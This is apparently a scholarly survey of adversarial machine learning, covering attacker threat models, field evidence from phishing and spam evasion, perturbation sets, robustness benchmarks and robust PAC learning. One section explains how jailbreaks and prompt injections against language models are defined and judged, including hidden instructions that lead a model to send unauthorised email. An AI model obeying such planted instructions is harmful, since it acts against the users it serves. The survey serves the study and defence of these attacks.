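Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to evade software that compares streams with the original broadcast. The stream must still show the match, but it need not look like the original. Viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they tolerate cropping, a wide border or a recording made by filming a television. Real pirates use such changes. A harasser who tries to upload compromising pictures of someone to a site that filters them has the same action space, because the person must remain recognisable. The people who see these pictures neither help the harasser nor try to detect the attack.

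Gilmer and colleagues illustrate the non-suspicious input setting with a group of people banned from an area, who want to get any one member past cameras that check faces against a list. Guards watch for odd behaviour but do not know the faces. A disguise must look like a real, mostly uncovered face, but it does not have to resemble any particular original. Without the guards, the attackers could wear anything, and the input would be unconstrained. The right action space therefore depends on the surroundings as well as on the model.

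Spammers and malware authors often build their inputs from scratch instead of altering a legitimate one. Image spam only had to deliver the advertisement, and malware only has to run and do its damage. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone has even more freedom, because the input only has to fool the phone's face recognition. The thief must make a physical object that the phone's sensors will accept, but Gilmer and colleagues treat this as a separate restriction that can apply in any of the five cases.

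When the attacker has no starting input, worst-case risk involves no average over x. Let C be the set of all messages that deliver a certain advertisement, and suppose a spammer may send any of them. The worst-case risk is 1 if at least one message z in C gets through and 0 if none does. Once the spammer has found such a message, they can send it as many times as they like. Goodfellow lists this repetition among the ways attacks violate the assumption that test examples are independent.

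### The argument against relying on small-change defences

Gilmer and colleagues aimed their taxonomy at a group of recent papers, of which they counted well over fifty, that used essentially the same rules. The attacker receives a random test input and may change it by at most a small distance in some norm. Many of these papers presented their defences as improvements in security, but that claim is open to dispute.

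1. A defence improves security only if it stops an attacker who might plausibly exist.
2. Plausible attackers seldom have to restrict themselves to tiny changes to an input they did not choose.
3. A model that withstands tiny changes may still fail under the larger changes that such attackers can make.
4. Defences against tiny changes therefore do not, by themselves, give security.

To support the claim about plausible attackers, the team looked for a real product or service where an attacker's input would have to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. They then reviewed the examples in the papers, the most common of which was a stop sign subtly altered to make self-driving cars crash. But a vandal can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing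 signs anyway, because signs also blow over in the wind. Another example was a licence plate altered so that a traffic camera misreads it. A driver who wants to avoid fines would do better to cover the plate with simulated mud, which also prevents a human reviewing the photograph from reading it.

The claim that protection does not carry over rests partly on an experiment with handwritten digits. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence at the time, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They left the strokes and their immediate surroundings alone and changed the background pixels by as much as they liked. The digits stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. In a second test, they drew a line at a random angle across each digit. Without any knowledge of the network, they needed a median of six tries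 to find an error. The original guarantee never covered such changes, but a harasser or a pirate could make them.

A defence can make some attacks easier. In the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified, ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake. Suppose an undefended model errs on 5% of ordinary inputs and a defended one on 13%. With ten independent tries, the attacker has a 40% chance of finding an error in the undefended model and a 75% chance in the defended one. Many of the defences in the survey raised the error rate on ordinary inputs.

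Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors on this point in the paper. He argues that for security, the share of ordinary inputs a model gets wrong matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat errors. A simple gradient attack reaches only a tiny part of the input space, yet it finds an error almost every time on most undefended models.

He would choose a model by how often attacks occur. If a defence lowers accuracy by *a* percentage points on clean inputs and raises it by *b* points on attacked ones, it improves overall accuracy when attacks make up more than *a*/(*a* + *b*) of all inputs. A defence called ALP, tested on the ImageNet collection of photographs, was worth using only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks. This calculation gives all errors equal weight and assumes the defence's measured accuracy under attack is correct. A stronger attack on the defended model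 would raise that threshold.

### Why study small changes at all

Goodfellow agrees that the norm-ball game does not model real security. He calls it a toy game but defends it as a tool for basic research. Its rules are clear, a computer can score the results using the original labels, and defenders have still found the game extremely hard to win.

Searching for small worst-case changes also helps to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the fault, whereas a deliberate search may find it directly.

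They also argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. This follows directly when realistic attackers can do everything the toy attacker can. If U(x) lies inside a larger set V(x) for every x, the robust risk under V is at least as high as under U. For example, a pirate who can crop a picture can also adjust its pixels slightly, so a copyright filter that fails under slight adjustments also fails against the pirate.

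The inference is weaker for an attacker who can place objects in front of a camera but cannot directly control pixels. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, think this situation is common. They had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, and concluded that most relevant attackers cannot make small changes to a model's inputs and would not be limited to small ones if they could. Resistance to small changes may be neither sufficient nor strictly necessary against such attackers.

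Goodfellow and others had also hoped that a solution to the toy game would generalise. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions by 2018 amounted to training directly on the measure of success and did not seem to carry over to other threat models.

### What attackers do in practice

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", the title of a study by Apruzzese and colleagues, summarizes what practitioners had told them. To check this claim, the team first searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these differed from anything in the training data. In a smaller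 set that the team examined closely, phishers had used simple tricks known for decades, such as blurring a company's logo.

The team looked only at pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. A successful attack may also never reach an incident database. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out real attackers computing gradients, and that some may do so even though no one has shown it yet.

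A larger study supports this. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran seven detectors on up to 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. The detectors did markedly worse on these pages than on the tidy data sets used to develop them. The team analysed 6,000 failures by hand and found that some phishers had removed the logo or changed its colour, and one had written "facebook" in capitals. Others had removed the login form that certain detectors look for. In the team's own tests, both simple visible edits and computed perturbations could defeat detectors that rely on logos, so phishers have little reason to do the extra work of computing perturbations.

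Phishers can change a page as much as they like, provided it still fools the victim. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) asked 470 people to tell real pages from phishing pages. Half saw ordinary phishing pages and half saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector. Three of the four kinds of laboratory-made evasion fooled people about as well as ordinary phishing did. People noticed added typos more often, yet tended to overlook a replaced background, which changes far more of the page. Evasive pages made by real phishers were easier to spot than ordinary phishing pages. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, a phishing page has to be non-suspicious, and distance from an original is a poor measure of that.

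Whether attackers could do more depends partly on their access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both see the model and submit inputs to it, which a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported that outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could see the model. The paper also compared the number of queries outsiders may make with the number needed by eleven published black-box attacks.

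| Number of queries | Share of respondents who allow it | Published attacks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – |
| Under 100 | 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 16% | – |

The remaining respondents did not answer. Few companies allow as many queries as most attacks need, but an attack that needs 1,000 would still work on the 24% of systems that allow at least that many. The respondents were volunteers describing their own systems, and the figures show what outsiders could attempt but not whether they have done so.

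Query counts also leave out the attacker's time. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing and used no adversarial machine learning. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three reported any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

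Real systems also consist of more than a model. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the early ones, which rely little on deep learning, block attackers who send many queries. The detector also delays its response, so spammers may not learn which of their actions it caught. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt even with full knowledge of the system, and that many weaknesses lay in the code that combined the outputs of several models. They recommend designing for the attacker's "work factor", the effort an attack takes. In the toy spam filter, the edit budget k would then be the largest number of edits a spammer can make at a profit. A spammer who earns 2.5 cents from a delivered message and spends 1 cent on each edit will make at most two edits.

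Some of the other evidence is less independent than it looks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases previously described as real-world attacks, most of them from a public list kept by MITRE. It warns that in some, academics attacked a real product without malice, and that in others the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade network intrusion detection, but its source for this claim is Apruzzese and colleagues.

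### Language models as the hard case

A large language model produces free text in response to almost any request, so it has no single task on which to count errors. Developers train such models to refuse certain requests, and a "jailbreak" is an input that gets a model to produce harmful content anyway. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that security is harder to define, achieve and measure for these models than for image classifiers.

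It is hard to decide when an attack on a language model has succeeded, because "harmful" has no formal definition. An image classifier's answer can simply be checked against the label. Early studies searched the model's answers for particular strings of text. Later ones mostly use another language model as the judge, but it has no formal definition to apply either. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if its content is harmless. People without expertise also struggle to judge answers, because they cannot tell whether dangerous-sounding instructions would work. A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful outputs that the judge misses.

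The definition also has to account for the usefulness lost when a model refuses. A model that refuses every request never produces harmful text, much as a spam filter that always answers "unsure" never makes a mistake. Accuracy on a fixed test set reveals this problem in a classifier, but the loss is harder to measure in a language model because its uses are open-ended and people disagree about what counts as helpful.

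When a developer wants a language model never to produce certain content, whatever the input, there is no starting input to stay close to, and so no obvious perturbation set U(x). With photographs, the correct answer depends on the starting image. Replacing a cat with a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack, so researchers used a norm ball to limit changes to the image and keep the correct answer the same. For the language model, as for a spam filter when the spammer may send any message, the worst-case risk is 1 as soon as one successful input exists. Two models can therefore both score 1 even if one fails constantly and the other fails once in a year of expert effort.

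A threat model that allows every input includes cases that nobody cares about. If a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the user has learned nothing new. Rando and colleagues point out that no agreed standard separates such trivial cases from real failures. The threat model may even let the attacker modify the model, for instance when its developer has published the weights. Such a threat model would be pointless for an image classifier, since the attacker could retrain it to misclassify images.

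Prompt injections are easier to define than jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for a user. If the attacker wants the model to send an unauthorised email, anyone can check whether it did, although the possible inputs are still unlimited. Definitions based on a single training example have become less clear. "Unlearning", for example, once meant producing a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen a given example. Developers now want to remove whole topics, and a model may know the plot of a *Harry Potter* book from reviews and encyclopedia articles without having seen the book.

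Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views, one of which is that the problems look harder because researchers have finally turned from toy games to real security. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for a similar change. But in making it, researchers gave up the clear rules and automatic scoring that had been Goodfellow's reason for studying norm balls.

Another view is that jailbreaks may be an easier problem than adversarial examples for image classifiers. A classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, while a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, which makes it hard to define the forbidden outputs and to test whether a model always avoids them.

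Others think it may be enough to add safeguards around a model that make failures rare, or point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that safeguards protect users and that average performance may have improved, but they worry that complicated and secret systems are difficult to test, and that most models still fail in the worst case. How much this matters depends on the harm, since a rare failure may be tolerable if it produces an insult but not if it gives someone the means to kill many people.

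One proposal is for papers to state whether they aim at real-world security or scientific understanding. A demonstration against a real system can be valuable if the harm is clear and immediate, even if nobody can define it precisely. For scientific understanding, the proposal is to study narrow formal problems in which researchers can measure progress, as they could with norm balls for images.

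## Perturbation sets, from norm balls to sets learned from data

Norm balls gave image research clear rules, but other choices of the perturbation set U(x) come closer to the changes that real images and texts undergo. Most of these sets are harder to search, and a model trained to withstand one set often fails on another.

### What a norm ball allows

A digital image is a list of numbers, so a change to it is also a list, δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d). Three norms are in common use for measuring the size of a change:

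$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|.$$

The ball of radius ε around x contains every x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The ℓ∞ ball limits the change to each coordinate, the ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean distance from x, and the ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes.

A CIFAR10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. Image files store each number as one of 256 brightness levels, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets an adversary move every number up or down by up to 8 levels. Each number can take up to 17 values, so the ball can hold up to 17³⁰⁷² images, a figure with 3,780 digits. Here is how the ℓ∞ budget compares with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and an ℓ1 radius of 12.

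| Ball | If all 3,072 numbers change equally | If the change is concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | 8 levels each | Still 8 levels each |
| ℓ2, radius 0.5 | 2.3 levels each | 127 levels on one number |
| ℓ1, radius 12 | About 1 level each | 255 levels on each of 12 numbers |

None of these balls contains another, so a guarantee for one does not imply a guarantee for the others.

Norm balls became standard partly because they are easy to compute with. For the ℓ∞ ball, moving an image back into the set during adversarial training only means clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original. Norm balls also make it possible to prove that a classifier is robust. Suppose a linear classifier answers + when its score w·x + b is positive. An ℓ∞ adversary can lower the score by at most ε‖w‖₁, so any input with a higher score than that is provably safe. If the classifier has 3,072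 weights, each of size 0.01, an adversary with a radius of 8/255 can lower the score by 0.96, while changing each pixel value by 8/255 in a random direction would typically shift it by less than 0.02. Researchers can also prove similar, usually looser, bounds for neural networks. Wong and Kolter (2020) observe in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* that the successful defences, whether tested or proven, need a perturbation set that someone can write down mathematically.

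The norms do not measure how different two pictures look to people. If the left half of a picture is black and the right half is white, hardly anyone would notice the edge moving by one pixel, but the move changes 96 numbers from one extreme to the other. The ℓ∞ distance is 1 and the ℓ2 distance is 9.8, about 32 and 20 times the usual radii. A three-by-three-pixel black sticker on the white half covers less than 1% of the picture and also lies outside all three balls. Wong and Kolter cite similar attacks, such as graffiti on traffic signs and specially made glasses that defeat face recognition. Enlarging the ball to include these changes would also let in changes that alter the true label, like the pineapple pasted over the goldfinch.

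### Other sets with a formula

The smallest step beyond a single ball is a union of several:

$$U(x) = B_\infty(x,\varepsilon_\infty)\cup B_2(x,\varepsilon_2)\cup B_1(x,\varepsilon_1).$$

When the perturbation set is a union of norm balls, the adversary may pick whichever ball works best on each image. If three attacks each defeat a model on 30% of images, its accuracy on the union is 70% if they all succeed on the same images and 10% if their successes don't overlap. A common training method runs every attack on each image and learns from the one that causes the highest loss, which can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses two CIFAR10 networks with the same architecture. The one trained only for ℓ1 robustness labels 8,706 of 10,000 unaltered test images correctly, and the one that Maini, Wong and Kolter trained on a union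 of all three balls labels 8,174. Their training methods also differ, which may explain some of the gap.

Rotations and translations need only three numbers, an angle θ and two shifts a and b:

$$U(x) = \{T_{\theta,a,b}(x) : |\theta|\le 30^\circ,\ |a|,|b|\le 3 \text{ pixels}\}.$$

If we count only whole degrees and whole pixels, this set has 61 × 7 × 7 = 2,989 members, so a computer can try them all. A more flexible version moves each pixel by its own small distance, which warps the image. Recolouring attacks shift colours in a similar way, for example by turning every patch of one shade of green slightly bluer.

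A Wasserstein ball treats brightness as a material that the adversary can move around. Let Π_ij be the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j, and c_ij the distance between them. The Wasserstein distance between images x and z is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns x into z:

$$W(x,z)=\min_{\Pi\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}c_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\ \ \sum_i\Pi_{ij}=z_j.$$

Moving a single white dot on a black background by one pixel changes the image by a Wasserstein distance of 1, and moving it by twenty pixels changes it by 20. The ℓ2 distance is √2 in both cases. A Wasserstein ball contains only images with the same total brightness, so it excludes the effect of a brighter lamp. Work on distribution shift uses the same distance to define a set around a data distribution instead of a single image.

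Perceptual distances compare images through the internal activations φ of a neural network, so the perturbation set is U(x) = {z : ‖φ(z) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε}. LPIPS, a popular choice, takes φ from an image classifier such as AlexNet. DreamSim adds training on human judgements of which pictures look alike. These distances track human perception better than norms, but Muthukumar and colleagues point out that the underlying networks are also vulnerable to adversarial attack. An attacker could look for an image that the metric rates as close to the original but a person would not. Moving an image back into the set is also slow and only approximate.

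For text, the usual set allows word substitutions. If A(w) contains the word w and its permitted replacements, then U(x) contains every text whose i-th word comes from A(xᵢ). A 20-word sentence with four replacements per word has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, variants. Permitted replacements are hard to choose because "cheap" can replace "inexpensive" in a review of a hotel's prices but not in a review of its furniture.

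### Learning the set from examples

Nobody has a formula for fog or for the light in a room at dusk, but anyone can photograph the same scene with and without them. Wong and Kolter start from such pairs, each consisting of an image x and an altered version x̃, and train a generator g that takes x and a short list of numbers u, called a code, and produces an altered image. The learned set contains everything the generator can produce from codes of limited length:

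$$U(x)=\{g(u,x) : \|u\|_2\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The set is curved and complicated in image space but is an ordinary ball in code space, so existing attacks, adversarial training and some proof methods work on it with little change.

A learned set might miss the changes it is supposed to describe, so Wong and Kolter define two conditions for judging it on real pairs of an example x and its changed version x̃. The "necessary subset" condition holds with error δ if U(x) contains some x′ within distance δ of x̃, so an adversary searching the set can find something close to the real change. The "sufficient likelihood" condition requires that random codes produce x̃ with at least a given average likelihood, which matters when drawing training images from the set at random.

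Their generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three networks. An encoder sees both images of a pair and proposes codes for the change. A prior network sees only x and predicts which codes are plausible. The decoder is g. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(u\mid \tilde x,x)}[\log p(\tilde x\mid u,x)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(u\mid\tilde x,x)\,\|\,p(u\mid x)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the altered image. The second penalises mismatch between the encoder's codes q and the prior network's codes p.

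Wong and Kolter prove that good training results lead to both conditions. The argument for the first is simplest when q and p match. Suppose the average squared error over all codes is e, and take a ball that holds half the probability. Some code in that ball must have a squared error of at most 2e, because otherwise the average would exceed e. When q and p differ, the proof needs a larger ball. The bound for the second condition is weaker and includes a factor that grows exponentially with the mismatch.

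Neither condition directly limits the size of the set. A set containing every possible image would satisfy the first condition perfectly, but a classifier could not be robust on it. The likelihood condition discourages such sets, since spreading probability over every possible image leaves little for the real changes. However, someone still has to choose ε and inspect the generator's output.

In the main experiment, the generator learned from CIFAR10 photographs with 12 kinds of severe blur, weather and digital damage. Wong and Kolter then trained classifiers in several ways and attacked them inside the learned set. A radius of 3.9 covers the codes of half the real corruptions, and 10.2 covers three quarters.

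| Training | Clean images | Three unseen corruptions | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ ball | 89.7% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| On the corrupted photographs | 90.6% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial, learned set | 94.6% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

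At the smaller radius, most of the benefit comes from the generator itself, since training on its random samples works nearly as well as training on adversarial ones. At the larger radius, adversarial training adds another 12 points. The last two methods have an advantage in the attack columns because only they were trained on the set that supplies the attacks. The column for unseen corruptions is a fairer comparison, and there training with the learned set beats training directly on corrupted photographs by almost five points.

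A second experiment trained a network to label the material in each part of a picture, using a thousand indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. Compared with training on the photographs themselves, adversarial training raised accuracy from 27.1% to 35.4% under the worst lighting in the learned set. It lowered accuracy from 45.2% to 41.7% under ordinary changes of lighting, so it is worth using only if worst-case accuracy matters.

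### Limits that depend on the direction of change

Muthukumar and colleagues' limit, which is tighter towards training images of other classes, needs labelled data instead of pairs. For each training image x′ of another class, let v be the direction from x to x′, as a vector of length 1. The threat of a change δ is

$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{x'}\frac{\max(\langle\delta,v\rangle,\,0)}{\tfrac12\|x'-x\|_2}.$$

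The numerator is the distance that δ covers in the direction of x′, or zero if δ points away from x′. A threat of 1 therefore means the change has gone halfway to an image of another class. Suppose the only such image lies two units to the right of x. A step of 0.8 to the right has a threat of 0.8, while a step of five units upwards or to the left has a threat of zero. The measure is anisotropic, meaning that it depends on the direction of the change as well as its size, and local, meaning that the same change can be harmless to one image and threatening to another.

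Each training image of another class excludes everything beyond a flat boundary, so the permitted set is convex and standard attacks can search it. The version for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, uses 50 representative images per class, giving 49,950 boundaries around each photograph. In an ideal version that uses the true class boundaries instead of training images, the true labelling rule is provably robust at every input up to a threat of 1, so full robustness within that limit never requires a wrong answer.

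On 150 combinations of corruption and severity, a single threshold on this threat measure admitted most corruptions and excluded changes that turned one class into another. A threshold on DreamSim could do the same, but no threshold on the ℓ∞ norm could. Unlike DreamSim, the threat measure doesn't need a network trained on human judgements. Its weakness, as in the example above, is that it counts a step of any length as harmless if no training image of another class lies in that direction.

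The team also restricted an ℓ∞ ball of radius 16/255 to low-threat changes and retested six robust ImageNet classifiers. The best classifier's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and another's rose from 4% to 17%. Accuracy could hardly fall, since the restriction only removes options from the adversary. The team also used a standard attack and moved its results into the smaller set afterwards, so an attack designed for that set would probably find more errors.

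### When the attacker uses a different set

Every set so far assumes that the defender has guessed the attacker's options correctly. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, to measure robustness when that guess is wrong. The benchmark attacks a model in six ways that the model's developers should not have used in training: ℓ1 changes, warping, changes to the compressed JPEG form of the image, fog, snow, and a striped texture called Gabor noise. The attacker controls details such as the pattern of the fog or the angle of the snow. Faint snowflakes placed by the attack did more damage than heavy random snowfall.

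Raw accuracies under different attacks are hard to compare because some attacks are stronger. The benchmark therefore divides a model's accuracy by the best accuracy that adversarial training against the same attack A can reach, each summed over six attack sizes:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

A score of 100 means the model does as well as if its developers had known about the attack. The overall score, mUAR, is the average over the six attacks.

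On 100 ImageNet classes, an undefended network had an mUAR of 14.0. Training on ℓ∞ changes of up to 4 brightness levels raised it to 42.3. Training on changes of up to 32 levels gave an mUAR of only 31.8, although it increased the score against ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1. Someone who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would therefore have chosen the model that did worse against other attacks. Training on ℓ2 changes gave an mUAR of 50.7, and adding ℓ∞ changes raised it to 50.9 but took twice the computation.

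Some robustness therefore carries over, even from ℓ2 noise to snow and warping. But an average over attacks is a lenient measure, because a real attacker can choose the attack that works. A model that withstands each of six attacks on half the images may withstand all six on very few of them.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), use the stricter measure. They distinguish the source set S(x), which the learner trains on, from the target set T(x), which the attacker uses, and call the attacker unforeseen if T strictly contains S. The quantity of interest is the gap between the worst-case losses on the two sets, L_T − L_S. To bound it, they split the model into a feature extractor φ and a final classifier, and define the variation of φ over a set N as

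$$V(\varphi,N)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|\varphi(x_1)-\varphi(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

If the loss changes by at most ρ per unit of the classifier's output, and the output by at most σ per unit of the features, the gap is at most ρσV(φ, T). This holds because the original image belongs to both sets, and its features are on average at most V(φ, T) away from those of the attacker's best input in T.

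The learner doesn't know T and so cannot compute V(φ, T). The bound therefore helps only if low variation on S implies low variation on T. This implication fails if S contains only the original image, because the variation on S is then always zero. For linear features, it holds between norm balls under a mild condition, and doubling the radius of a ball doubles the variation. Across 315 saved versions of a neural network, variation on the ℓ∞ ball of radius 16/255 was at most 1.72 times that on the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. Variation on the union of the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 and the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 was up to 16 times that on the ℓ2 ball alone. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and that nobody has proved such a relation for neural networks in general.

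Their remedy, variation regularisation, adds λ times the variation on S to the adversarial training loss. They tested it on CIFAR10 with a network trained on the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. Rows three to six each add one kind of change to that ball.

| What the attacker may do | Adversarial training | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255 (the source set) | 47.5% | 48.8% |
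| Also ℓ∞ changes up to 12/255 | 28.1% | 33.7% |
| Also ℓ2 changes up to 1 | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Also warping | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Also recolouring | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| All of these | 2.5% | 12.6% |

The fall from 47.5% to 2.5% is strong evidence that a robustness figure means little outside the set it refers to. Regularisation recovered about ten points but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten points. It worked better with training on the LPIPS distance, raising accuracy on a slightly different union from 2.1% to 24.9% while lowering accuracy on unaltered images by only 1.5 points. Doubling the LPIPS radius without regularisation gave 27.8%, but reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 86.6% to 71.6%.

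### Robust accuracy in 2026

Despite these alternatives, the field's headline figures still come from norm balls. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's entries with undefended models in July 2026. At that time, the most robust model in each category had the following accuracies.

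| Data and perturbation set | Under attack | Same model, no attack | Best undefended model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on the first of these tasks, against the weaker attacks of the time. The three leading models and the newest model on the leaderboard all date from 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere. The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best undefended models often have different architectures. In the two ℓ∞ categories, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet than undefended models of the same or similar architecture.

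Perfect scores may be impossible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) set an earlier CIFAR10 record of 73.7% and estimated that accuracy levels off below 100% as model size, data and computation grow. People also misclassified many of the altered images that the record-setting network got wrong, because some changes inside the ball destroy or alter what the image shows. The remaining 25-point gap on CIFAR10 is therefore partly due to the perturbation set. A high score also does not guarantee that a model categorizes images as people do, as *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found with ImageNet classifiers built to withstand changes of 4/255.

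## What can be learned when the perturbation set is known

When the perturbation set U is fixed and known, the main question is how many examples a learner needs to reach low robust risk. From 2019 to 2026, the best general bound could grow exponentially with the VC dimension d of the hypothesis class H. In August and September 2026, researchers reduced this bound to the same order as for ordinary learning, provided the learner may return a majority vote instead of a single member of H.

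### Robust PAC learning

The standard definitions come from Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*. The learner receives m clean examples, drawn independently from an unknown distribution D, and returns a predictor ĥ. The adversary changes only test inputs. In the agnostic case, H is robustly PAC learnable with respect to U if for every ε and δ there is a sample size m such that, whatever D is, with probability at least 1 − δ

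$$R_U(\hat h; D) \le \inf_{h\in H} R_U(h; D) + \varepsilon.$$

In the realizable case, this has to hold only for distributions on which some member of H has zero robust risk, so the right-hand side is just ε.

Ordinary learning is the special case in which U(x) contains only x. It requires on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting. A robust bound that holds for every U can't be lower, because it must cover this case.

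ERM reaches nearly these rates in ordinary learning because, with enough examples, the training error of every member of H is close to its true risk. For RERM, the same argument requires robust training errors to be close to robust risks, which holds if the "robust loss class" has finite VC dimension. For each h in H, this class contains a function that indicates whether h makes a robust error on a given example. Its VC dimension can be infinite even when H has d = 1.

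### A class that defeats every proper learner

Montasser and colleagues use this gap to build a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. The perturbation sets are ordinary balls of a fixed radius. A small version of the construction has six inputs, all labelled +, whose balls do not overlap.

H contains one predictor for every pair of balls. The predictor outputs − at one point in each of the two balls and + everywhere else, and no two predictors output − at the same point. There are 15 pairs, so H has 15 predictors, each of which makes a robust error on exactly two of the six inputs.

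We have d = 1 because H cannot label any two points in all four ways. If it could, one predictor would output − at both points and another would output − at only one of them. These two predictors would then share a private point, which the construction rules out.

Now let D be uniform over four of the six inputs. The predictor whose private points lie in the other two balls has zero robust risk, so the problem is realizable. Suppose a proper learner sees two of the four inputs, x₁ and x₂. The clean labels don't help it choose a predictor, because all 15 predictors label every unperturbed input correctly. It can infer only that two of the remaining four inputs also belong to D. Every predictor fails on two inputs, so the learner does best to return one that fails on two unseen inputs. Each of these belongs to D with probability one half, so on average one of D's four inputs is vulnerable and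 the expected robust risk is 25%.

The general version has 3m inputs, predictors that fail on m of them, and a distribution over the other 2m. Montasser and colleagues prove that for any proper learner given m examples, some such distribution leads to a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A larger sample would reveal all of D, so they combine one such group of inputs and predictors for every m into a single class. Each group's predictors output − on the inputs of all other groups, which keeps d at 1 and makes them useless outside their own group. No sample size is enough for a proper learner on the combined class. Raman and colleagues later built a class for probabilistic robustness following the same pattern.

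A majority vote of any three of the 15 predictors solves the problem. No two predictors err at the same point, so at every point at least two of the three are right, and the vote has zero robust risk. The vote never outputs −, so it is not in H. In the combined class, a single training example shows which group to take the three predictors from.

The class is artificial, and Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper learners also fail for neural networks of the kind people use.

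### The first improper learner

The same paper proves that, for every perturbation set U, every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable by a learner that returns a vote among predictors.

1. The learner runs RERM on every subset of a certain size, of order d, and keeps the resulting predictors as candidates.
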